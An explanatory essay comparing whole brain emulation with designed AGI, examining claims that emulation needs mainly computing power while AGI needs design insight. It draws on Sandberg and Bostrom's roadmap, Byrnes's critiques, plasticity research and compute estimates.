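# Hardware and software on the way to human-level machines: whole brain emulation compared with designed AGI

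## Two routes to a machine mind and what each was said to need

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. A good enough copy would behave essentially like the original. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar goal, is a machine that matches humans in nearly all cognitive work. Engineers would design or train it without copying anyone's brain. In training, engineers choose the general form of a program, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs improve.

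Nobody has emulated a human brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, rates both the scanning methods and the models of neurons as far from ready. People have nevertheless argued for decades about whether emulation or designed AGI is the shorter route. Later writers sharpened a contrast drawn in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) into the claim that emulation mostly needs more computing power, because evolution has already produced the software, while AGI also needs ideas that nobody has had yet. Sandberg and Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They called it a first draft and said it was speculative in many places.

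### Neurons, and models of neurons

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, each keep a voltage across their outer membrane, which signals from other neurons raise or lower. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs down a thin fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, it releases a chemical that nudges the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. A complete map of which neuron connects to which is called a connectome.

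Synapses also change, and this plasticity is how a brain learns. Some changes fade within seconds. Others alter a synapse's strength over minutes or hours, and whole synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks. A model without plasticity can process information for a while but cannot form a memory.

A computer model of all this uses numbers to record the state of the brain at one moment, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Local update rules determine how each number changes in the next small step of time, given the numbers around it. In a simple model, each neuron has a single voltage. It adds up its inputs, fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, and resets. A finer model divides the neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and its own channels for charged atoms, and a still finer one also tracks the chemicals inside each compartment.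 Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven such levels of detail, from whole functional modules of the brain down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop guessed that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that track the chemicals in each compartment.

The choice of level matters because a more detailed model needs more computing but less understanding of the brain. A coarse model takes little computing to run, but writing one requires knowing what a whole brain region computes. Modelling molecules requires little more than known physics and chemistry, but it takes an enormous amount of computing.

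"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation" here. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by reproducing what the old processor and memory did, without modelling the electric currents in the old chips. Their definition can be put in symbols. Let a system have a state *x*, which changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let it produce outputs *O*:

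*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*(*t*), *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. So a program that learned to write letters exactly like one woman's would simulate her letter-writing, but it would emulate her brain only if it reached each sentence by the steps her brain takes.

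No emulation could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise in a real brain. Anything the emulation does is then something the original might have done.

They also distinguish grades of success. An emulation of a generic human brain would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An emulation of an individual would also keep most of that person's memories and skills, and its activity would resemble that person's brain activity more than anyone else's. Whole brain emulation in the full sense means the individual grade, but the generic grade would be enough for someone who only wants a machine of human ability.

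### The contrast between the routes

Hardware here means computing power, memory and the links between chips. Microscopes, slicing machines and other laboratory equipment are instruments, and counting them as hardware causes much of the confusion in this debate. Design insight means knowledge of how to build a system that thinks, which a bigger computer does not provide by itself.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom drew the contrast cautiously. They wrote that emulation is a formidable problem, but that it appears to have a well-defined goal and seems achievable by extrapolating current technology. For artificial intelligence, by contrast, "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". This leaves open which of the two is further away.

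Forecasters had long tried to date human-level AI by extending the trend in computer hardware. In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought this method better suited to emulation, where the software for intelligence is "already written". Emulation seemed to them to rest mostly on scaling up existing tools such as microscopy and large simulations of cortex. It might therefore be largely an engineering problem, and they expected its date to be more predictable than that of other kinds of AI.

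The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?*, an essay from about 2013, states the contrast between the two routes most bluntly. It concludes that processing power alone may largely determine when someone creates an upload (an emulated person), whereas AGI also requires "fundamental progress in methodological implementation", meaning design insight. The essay reasons that the brain already exists, so someone could copy it without knowing how to build a mind. Yet it also concedes that the copyist must wait for neurobiologists to work out how the brain's small components behave. Emulation would therefore depend on a scientific discovery of unknown size, which weakens the claim that it needs mainly processing power.

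A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described the appeal of emulation as that of "stealing" a technology instead of designing it. It would be as if an advanced civilisation kept its machines locked up nearby and humans only had to get better at picking locks. Progress in lock-picking would yield nothing for years and then everything at once. The same discussion reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% picked whole brain emulation, while nobody among the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

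Doubts about AGI software are older than any of these texts. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast machines of greater than human intelligence from the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He already expected writing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", and so expected such machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In a later reprint, with additions from 2003, he went further and said the best argument against his forecast was that people might build computers with all the raw power they needed and still fail to organise the parts. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, each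 thousandfold improvement in hardware adds only the same fixed amount to what software can do.

If Vinge's worry is right, we cannot predict when AGI will arrive by extrapolating hardware trends. Muehlhauser and Salamon in effect applied the same method to whole brain emulation, the one case where the worry seemed not to apply.

### What an emulation needs

Whether it really does not apply depends on what else an emulation needs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, lists four conditions, all of which have to hold before the first emulation can run:

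1. enough computing power to simulate a brain at a sufficiently fine level of detail;
2. a project with the budget to buy that computing power;
3. a technology that can scan at least one human brain at that level of detail;
4. enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

Only the computing power is hardware in the ordinary sense. The budget is money, the scanner is an instrument, and the neuroscience is knowledge. Sandberg's model makes the consequence plain. Let *C* be the computing power an emulation requires, *B* the budget, and *M*(*t*) the computing power that one dollar buys in year *t*. The hardware is ready in the first year when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*. The emulation itself arrives at

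*T* = max(*T*<sub>hardware</sub>, *T*<sub>scanning</sub>, *T*<sub>neuroscience</sub>),

the latest of the three dates. If the neuroscience is late, cheaper chips do not bring the emulation forward by a day, though they do mean that more copies, or faster ones, can run once it comes.

Sandberg says the date for the neuroscience is the hardest of these to estimate. It depends on research funding, on whether the chosen methods happen to suit facts that are still unknown, and partly on luck and skill. In his model, this date has three times the spread of the date for scanning, which he treats as engineering on the scale of the human genome project.

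The 2008 roadmap contains the same warning, though people who quote the roadmap for its slogan tend to overlook it. Sandberg and Bostrom sort the necessary technologies by who has a reason to pay for them. A mass market drives the development of computers, while research grants and niche uses drive microscopy, image processing and the modelling of neurons. The last group has few backers outside emulation. It consists of scanning very large volumes of tissue, recognising cell types and synapses automatically, and measuring from an image how a synapse functions. Sandberg and Bostrom say this group is the hardest to forecast. Extra money can fairly easily buy more scanners or computers, they add, but it is less effective at closing gaps in the understanding of neurons. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) similarly complains that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the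 technologies it depends on, and that slow progress in one of the others could hold up everything.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that whole brain emulation would most likely be limited by both computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities. They assumed that a model at the level of neurons and synapses is detailed enough, and that researchers find accurate ways to simulate what happens at that level.

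### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that emulation needs little design insight is mostly a claim about brains. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that copying a brain requires the low-level facts and the local update rules, but not knowing why the whole brain thinks. They admit that some understanding of function is necessary for choosing which data to collect and for testing the result. Their case also requires a level of detail below which the finer workings matter only in summary, as a programmer can ignore the currents in a chip. If brains have no such level, they say, emulation is infeasible. The natural test is a small animal such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986. If a model built from a worm's wiring and the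 rules for its cells behaves and learns as that worm did, the claim becomes much stronger. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack an insight or only a measurement. In 2008, for example, nobody had detailed electrical recordings from most of the worm's neurons.

Another claim is that hardware holds emulation back. To assess it, one can estimate the computing power needed at each level of detail, compare it with that of existing machines, and set the gap beside the cost of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulations of larger and larger animals should appear one after another as computers improve. If scanning or modelling comes last, there will be little progress even after powerful computers exist, and then the step from simple animals to humans could be quick. Ample computing power without a convincing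 emulation of a worm would therefore be evidence against the hardware claim.

The remaining claim is that AGI needs design insight as well as hardware. Enough computing power could replace insight, since a programmer could rerun something like evolution until intelligence appeared. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises a rough calculation by Bostrom that this would take more computing power than anyone could obtain for about a century, although it might be done more efficiently. So the claim has to mean that AGI needs insight given the computing power people could realistically obtain, and the question becomes how much insight contributes. Researchers can hold computing power fixed and measure how much better newer methods do than older ones. They can also ask how much of the ability of the most capable current systems came from new ideas and how much from applying known ideas on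 a larger scale.

Even if AGI does need insight, that would not settle which route is shorter. Insights can come quickly when many people are looking for them, and a scanning programme can take decades even if it needs none. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* has AGI arriving first, and gives the physical work of scanning and testing brain tissue as a main reason why emulation could not follow within a few months.

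## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

If emulation needs little design insight, someone could copy a brain and get a working mind without knowing why its cortex is built as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom present this as a hypothesis and list most of the assumptions it rests on.

1. *Computability.* A computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour.
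2. *Scale separation.* Somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions lies a level of detail below which the finer facts matter only in summary.
3. *Parts and rules.* At that level, a database of the brain's parts and connections, together with the local update rules, settles what the brain does next.
4. *Tractable components.* Researchers can come to know the parts well enough to simulate them accurately.
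5. *Conclusion.* Nobody needs to know why the circuits produce thought.

The conclusion depends on separating two kinds of knowledge. Functional understanding, in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, means knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Detail knowledge means knowing what that organisation is and how it responds to signals. One of their examples is brain rhythms, which may help to bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the modeller has never heard of the binding theory. Eth (2017) makes the same distinction in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, where an AI built loosely on the brain's principles would need more conceptual understanding and an emulation would need more understanding of details. The argument is only that detail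 knowledge is enough, and acquiring it would still take a lot of neuroscience.

Computability is probably the safest of the premises, though it draws some of the loudest objections. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis holds that nobody can compute a brain, because the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, answered him in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. Koene said that no copy is infinitely precise, but digital audio still captures what listeners care about. He added that brains have features that make them more predictable, such as redundant groups of neurons that carry the same signal. An unpredictable system can still be computable. Computers routinely simulate turbulent weather, even though they cannot track a particular storm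 for a month. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that whether a computer of practical size could do the calculation for a brain is a separate question.

### The games console

The argument works for an old games console. In the notation introduced earlier, the console's state *x* is the content of its memory and registers, the input *I* is the player's button presses, and the rule *f* is the processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the memory. A programmer can write an emulator, which applies the same rule to a copy of the same memory, without knowing anything about any particular game. Once the emulator loads the cartridge's data, it reproduces the game's monsters, music and even its bugs.

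The definition of emulation requires the copy's rule *F* to equal *f* up to a relabelling of states. Suppose one memory cell holds a score between 0 and 255, and each press of a button adds one, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *I*(*t*), wrapping round to 0 after 255. An emulator might store *X* = 255 − *x* instead, which gives the rule *X*(*t*+1) = *X*(*t*) − *I*(*t*). This still counts as emulation, because translating *X* back into *x* recovers the original rule. A program that only stored film of the screen for ten thousand sequences of button presses would match the console on those sequences but fail on others, so it would not be an emulation.

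The right level of detail can vary between parts of the same system. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the electronics, while reproducing a sum does not.

A brain differs from a documented chip in several ways that matter for copying it. The chip's makers wrote a manual and designed its circuits so that small changes in voltage never flip a bit. Every game console of the same model follows the same rules, and playing a game does not alter the processor. The emulator's author also knows what a working game looks like, and so can see at once when something has gone wrong. The brain has no manual, and its levels of organization did not evolve to be easy to separate. Neurons vary, and the tissue that does the processing also stores memories and changes with use.

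Noise makes a brain easier to copy in one respect. The strict definition allows the copy to start with an error of up to ε<sub>2</sub>, but requires it to stay within ε<sub>1</sub> of the original afterwards. A copy of a chaotic system cannot do this, because small errors grow too quickly. If the error doubled every ten milliseconds, an initial error of one part in a million would be as large as the signal itself after a fifth of a second. The weaker standard therefore requires only that errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can lead to different behaviour. This is compatible with the weaker standard, because an emulation that decides differently has still done something the original might have done.

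The weaker standard is more convincing for random errors than for constant ones. Noise strengthens a synapse at one moment and weakens it at the next, but if a model has one type of receptor closing slightly too slowly, it is wrong in the same direction in every cell with that receptor for as long as the emulation runs. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, argued in 2009 that small errors in modelling the brain's basic unit might average out as noise, or might add up to large differences in behaviour, as can easily happen when a computer's processor malfunctions at a small but regular rate. He wrote that nobody yet knew which low-level details a simulation could safely omit.

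### Where the details might stop mattering

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the idea of scale separation from physics. Physicists can predict how patterns of light in a laser grow and decay without following the atoms that emit the light. In a turbulent fluid, however, a prediction has to include the smallest eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have a scale separation. A model might replace a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for its strength, or track the concentration of a chemical instead of its individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat whole minicolumns, which are small columns of cortical neurons, as units without simulating the neurons inside them.

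The *New Atlantis* writer doubted that anyone had shown such layers to exist in the mind. A computer has a program, an instruction set used to write it, a processor that carries out the instructions, and physical properties, such as the colour of the casing, that make no difference. He thought emulation would become possible only when researchers could identify all four in the brain. He asks for slightly too much, because a person can write a console emulator without knowing the program it will run. But anyone copying a brain would still have to know what the basic units are, what rules they follow and what to leave out.

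Robin Hanson gives an evolutionary reason for optimism in *The Age of Em* (2016). He argues that because brains evolved to process signals, evolution should have made that processing robust, with the physical variables that carry signals mostly isolated from the far more numerous ones that do not. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work although they leave out most of the biology they replace. These devices give his argument limited support, because an artificial ear sits at the edge of the nervous system and sends its signals to a living brain that can learn to use them. Koene's favourite example is deeper in the brain: Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus, which replaces part of a region involved in memory. It suggests to Koene that an emulation may often need to capture only the timing and pattern of spikes, though he still expects some places to need finer modelling.

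In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue about a plan to emulate humans before 2040, one participant gives the standard version of another argument, which is based on speed. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. That leaves chemicals time to diffuse only across the narrow gap of a synapse, so everything else must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. The participant concludes that the processing behind thought happens in membranes and synapses, and that a copyist can ignore the chemical marks on DNA and most of the rest of the cell.

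The same participant warns against reading too much into this. Membranes contain many kinds of protein, probably dozens of them different enough to matter, and a map of the brain's shapes and connections does not show which proteins are where. Another participant objects that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, influence synapses and the speed of conduction. The reasoning also rules out slow processes only as steps in a quick thought. A slow process can still set the conditions under which quick thoughts happen, and change those conditions by the next day.

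Eth notes that neuroscientists once pictured neurons as simple nodes passing spikes across passive synapses. Since then they have found computation inside dendrites (a neuron's branching inputs) and axons (its output fibre), around 200 less common signalling chemicals, and neurons that affect one another through local electric fields without any synapse. He says most of these findings were surprises and it would be naive to expect no more. This record suggests that people have tended to underestimate how much detail an emulation needs, though it does not show that the brain lacks a usable level of detail.

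In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene treat the choice of fidelity as a trade-off between a model's performance and the cost of collecting its data and running it, and they propose using functional tests to guide that choice. This is sensible engineering, but it requires somebody to know what function to test for.

### Learning the rules without knowing the purpose

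In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) makes the most detailed argument against copying a brain without understanding it. He contrasts two imaginary pieces of source code. One is an enormous list, recording that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse, and so on. The other contains readable learning algorithms, with variables called things like "value function", and numbers loaded from a scan of one person's brain. Byrnes thinks the readable version might work and the list will not. He wants the scan made in either case, but objects to the plan to emulate the brain from it without understanding how the brain works.

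Byrnes's first example is breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, deep in the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which releases milk. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells, according to the history by Gareth Leng that Byrnes draws on. No synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, so the usual picture couldn't explain how they fired in sync. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the dendrites, which normally receive signals, release oxytocin and another class of chemicals, and these spread through the surrounding tissue to neighbouring cells. Someone who had mapped every synapse and measured how each neuron turns synaptic input into spikes would have missed this mechanism.

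Byrnes concludes that building upwards from the parts is very hard even for people who know exactly what behaviour they want to reproduce, and must be harder for those who do not. A defender of the 2008 argument could answer that the researchers did eventually succeed, and that they had been missing a fact about a part, which is the sort of fact the argument always required. That is fair up to a point, but they knew a fact was missing only because they knew about the bursts. The crux is whether people can recognise which details matter without some idea of what the circuit is for.

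Another of Byrnes's examples challenges the assumption, common among people drawn to copying, that a brain combines a few types of component into many different circuits, so that cataloguing the components is the shorter job. He cites the synaptic triad, an arrangement in the thalamus (a relay region of the brain) where three neurons meet instead of two and one of them sends its signal out through a dendrite. If such oddities are common, there may be about as many components to characterise as circuits to understand, and copying would save no work. He puts the number of circuits at no more than the low thousands, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and those have to build the whole body too. A single example does not show how common such oddities are, so it is better read as a reason to count them.

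Both sides of this argument can draw on the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit in the gut. Sandberg and Bostrom name it as one of the few neural networks whose models are not far simpler than the real thing. Byrnes quotes a passage from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, which he says he has not checked, reporting that decades of work on the circuit's thirty-odd neurons have still not fully revealed how its functions emerge. Both may be right, since a model can reproduce a rhythm that nobody can explain, and that would be a small case of copying without understanding. According to the passage, the same neuron can also behave very differently in different animals and change its composition over time. This is a greater difficulty for copying, because rules learned from one lobster may not fit another.

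Koene takes a position between the two camps. On the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that he used to stress how little one needs to know about the brain as a whole, but that this now seemed to him a bit naive. That view assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them correctly into a model's parameters and chosen the right model, and each assumption needs testing. To check that a model behaves like a human hippocampus, researchers must already know a good deal about how a human hippocampus behaves. He says they don't need to understand the particular person, because the scan supplies whatever makes the brain that person's. Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he doubts that scientists will have a complete account at this level of even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future,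 and he expects brain-inspired AI to arrive sooner.

Sandberg and Bostrom conceded in 2008 that testing an emulation takes some understanding of function, and Koene's version greatly expands that concession. But someone can know enough to check a hippocampus without being able to design one, just as a doctor can tell that a patient's memory has failed without being able to build a memory.

### One wiring diagram, many behaviours

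Koene also complained to Muehlhauser that the 2008 report dealt almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure, although he had attended the workshop behind it. He said the report did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals.

A circuit of two neurons shows why structure is not enough. Let A excite B and B excite A, and suppose a scan has revealed both connections but not how strongly each cell responds. Call those unknown strengths *a* and *b*:

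A(*t*+1) = *a* × B(*t*),  B(*t*+1) = *b* × A(*t*).

If A starts at 1 and B at 0, A is at *a* × *b* two steps later. The same wiring diagram can therefore produce different behavior depending on the connection strengths. If both strengths are 0.5, activity falls to a quarter every two steps and dies away. If both are 1, it continues indefinitely at the same level, and if both are 1.5, it more than doubles every two steps.

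Recording A alone reveals the product *a* × *b*, which is enough to predict A's activity indefinitely and to predict whether B's will fade. It does not distinguish *a* = *b* = 0.5 from *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 1, though B is twice as active when *b* = 1. A few recordings therefore remove much of the uncertainty, and how much depends on which cells one records and what one wants to predict.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). In a recurrent network, neurons feed back on each other, as A and B do. According to the summary in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), the theory has established that a connectome alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, because one wiring diagram allows many activity patterns, but that recordings from a small subset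 of the neurons can identify the real one.

This mostly supports the case for copying, because what is missing is measurement, and nobody has to understand what the circuit is for. However, theory of this kind assumes that the model's equations have the right form and lack only the right numbers, whereas the oxytocin researchers were missing a whole mechanism. The recordings also have to come from living tissue, so a brain preserved after death and then sliced would not supply them.

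Someone copying a brain would not need the recordings if a cell's appearance revealed its properties. The 2023 dialogue mentions a hypothesis of the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, that each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse, and that a cell's type can be identified from its shape alone. There would then be a few hundred sets of unknown numbers instead of billions. The participant who raises the idea thinks it unlikely, because much of memory seems to be stored in how many receptors each synapse has relative to others. The size of a synapse might reveal this number too, but that would take luck.

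The dialogue also proposes a test of the whole chain. Researchers would grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, thin enough for a microscope to record the activity of every cell while the cells are alive. They would then slice and scan the same clump, build a model from the scan alone, and compare the model's activity with the recording. This is a good test of identification, and researchers could repeat it many times. Its weakness is that an organoid has no behaviour to check. Another worry in the dialogue is that researchers would adjust parameters endlessly, with a model flexible enough to fit the data closely and still be wrong.

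### Rules that act over hours and days

Everything so far mainly concerns how a brain with fixed synapses passes signals around. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares a scan of such a brain to a list of the weights in a trained artificial network, the adjustable numbers that training has set. The comparison breaks down in one place. Engineers can stop training a network and go on using it, while a brain goes on learning for as long as it works. An emulation therefore needs two sets of rules. With *v* for the voltages and *w* for the strengths of the synapses, they look like this:

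*v*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*(*t*), *v*(*t*), *w*(*t*)),  *w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) + *h*(recent activity, chemistry of the cell).

The rule *f* acts over milliseconds. The memo describes its equations as well established and this part as probably tractable, though how finely to model each neuron remains open. The rule *h* governs learning, and the memo describes it as the critical uncertainty. One reason is that when a synapse changes overnight, the change in any single step is far too small to see, because a day contains 864 million steps at ten thousand steps a second. An experimenter can test a neuron's immediate response many times in an afternoon, but a change that takes eight hours allows perhaps one trial a day.

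The microscopes that can resolve synapses across a large piece of tissue work on dead tissue and destroy it, so nobody can use them to observe the same synapse twice. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but the conditions may not resemble those in a brain. Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens under particular laboratory stimuli, but nobody knows whether they hold for natural activity.

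Byrnes also gives an example of a slow rule that could confuse an experimenter who does not suspect it. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards. If the sickness comes within minutes, or after several days, no aversion forms. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a mechanism that seems to explain this timing. In neurons of the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, a new flavour sets off two molecular changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds of input affected these neurons would get different results from the same stimulus on different days, and could not tell why from the data. In terms of the formal definition, the list of variables making up *x* would be incomplete.

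Adding the missing molecules to the list fixes this case, but Byrnes thinks there are many like it. Some receptors simply open a channel and change a neuron's voltage, which is easy to model. Others set off chains of chemical reactions inside the cell that can alter its gene activity or plasticity rules over almost any length of time.

Errors in the learning rules may also do more damage. The memo notes that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while antidepressants, lost sleep or a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme affect mood, memory or style of thought. It infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would be recognisably the same person with a changed personality, as if on long-term medication. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The memo also cites benzodiazepines, which impair the forming of memories, but these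 drugs act directly on fast signalling between neurons, so their effects can't be attributed to the slow learning rules alone.

For now, most work avoids the problem by keeping the synapses fixed. The memo includes here the estimates in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which leave out long-term plasticity. A companion overview on the report's website (2025) also omits hormones and glial cells. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not for longer.

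The best reply in defense of copying is that all this missing knowledge is still about the brain's parts. Researchers can learn how a given type of synapse changes after a given history without knowing what makes a brain intelligent. The memo describes the required data as a long list of entries, each giving the state that a neuron of a certain type reaches after a certain time, given its starting state and inputs. Laboratories could grow neurons by the million, stimulate them, preserve them at set moments and read out their chemistry. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million such measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Each batch of neurons would need one to three months to mature, regardless of funding. Since most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, the field might have to pay only once to learn the rules for how neurons change.

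Molecular simulation is the other way to fill in the list. It records every step of a reaction instead of only the end point, but with current methods each measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. In one benchmark the memo cites, a computing node took about ten days to simulate ten seconds of a single signalling pathway in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that time, but they can't make a neuron in a dish mature faster.

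Neither estimate includes the number of measurements needed. If each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of its neighbours, a million might be enough, according to the memo. If the rules depend heavily on context, the number could exceed a hundred million, and it would help to know beforehand which contexts matter. Eth's doubts are especially relevant here, because he expects neurons in a dish to behave differently from neurons in a living brain. He argues that emulation will probably have to wait for nanoscale probes that can observe synapses working inside a living brain. Such probes would be better instruments rather than a better understanding of the brain, so the 2008 argument could still hold despite his objection, but nobody has built them yet.

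## What the argument implies for the software of AGI

If the 2008 argument is right, someone who knew the brain's parts and local update rules could copy a mind without understanding it. This would show that software for general intelligence exists and set an upper limit on how much insight such software requires. AGI's builders would still need software of their own, because they would not be copying anyone. The argument does not imply that this software must be very hard to write, though people sometimes infer that.

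### Existence

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical process using that much power is enough for general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that even in his most pessimistic scenario, where AI never pays for itself, people could still build a machine at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, because von Neumann was a physical object. If the brain is also computable, a computer could run the same process, though perhaps on far more than 20 watts.

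Whether people can find the software is a separate question. Evolution found it without insight, but had hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of animals to work with. There is also a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to wonder about it would live on such a planet and see that evolution had succeeded. The existence of brains is therefore weak evidence about how hard the search was.

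In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the same fact to argue for a stronger claim, that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" nobody has yet discovered. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet that design let humans invent farming, science and rockets.

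Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Storing a single byte for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 170 terabytes, over 200,000 times as much. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from growth and learning. The system that does the learning can be described in 750 megabytes, provided there is a living cell to read the description.

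A short program can still be very hard to find, since there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible programs only 100 bits long. Byrnes accepts this. In 2025 he answered the objection that somebody would already have found such an algorithm by pointing out that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He added that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

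### An upper bound

Let *K*(*C*) be the least design insight that would let someone with computing power *C* build human-level software. Extra computing power never makes the job harder, so *K* falls or stays level as *C* grows. If an emulation works with computing power *C*<sub>e</sub>, then

*K*(*C*<sub>e</sub>) ≤ the insight needed to describe the brain's parts and their rules.

This result rebuts the view that human-level software must wait for a theory of mind, but it is narrow. Someone with a thousandth of *C*<sub>e</sub> learns nothing from it, because *K* might be far higher with that little computing power. It also leaves out the scan, which supplies terabytes of measurements that nobody had to design.

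The scan matters because it includes what an adult has already learned, which a designed system has to get from somewhere else. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) points out that people who seem to learn to drive in thirty hours have already been learning for about two decades before the first lesson. Comparing an emulation with an untrained program therefore overstates how much of the difference comes from insight rather than prior learning.

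### Trading insight for computing power

Insight saves computing power because it shows which details a program can leave out. The table below starts with a model of every molecule and ends with a compact designed algorithm.

| What the program tracks | What its writer must know | Computing power, with a spiking-neuron model as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual molecules | Physics and chemistry | 10<sup>25</sup> |
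| Chemistry in each compartment of a neuron | Which reactions matter, and their rates | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Voltage in each compartment | How each type of channel opens and closes | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Spikes of whole neurons | A short rule for each type of neuron and synapse | 1 |
| The variables of a learning algorithm | What the cortex computes and how it learns | perhaps 10<sup>−4</sup> |

The ratios for the four kinds of brain model come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates. The last entry uses Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card, at very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, could run a human-level system at human speed. The computing power falls by about 29 orders of magnitude from the top row to the bottom. The rows are ranked by insight, but insight has no unit, so the spacing between them has no meaning. Nobody has checked any of the rows against a working mind.

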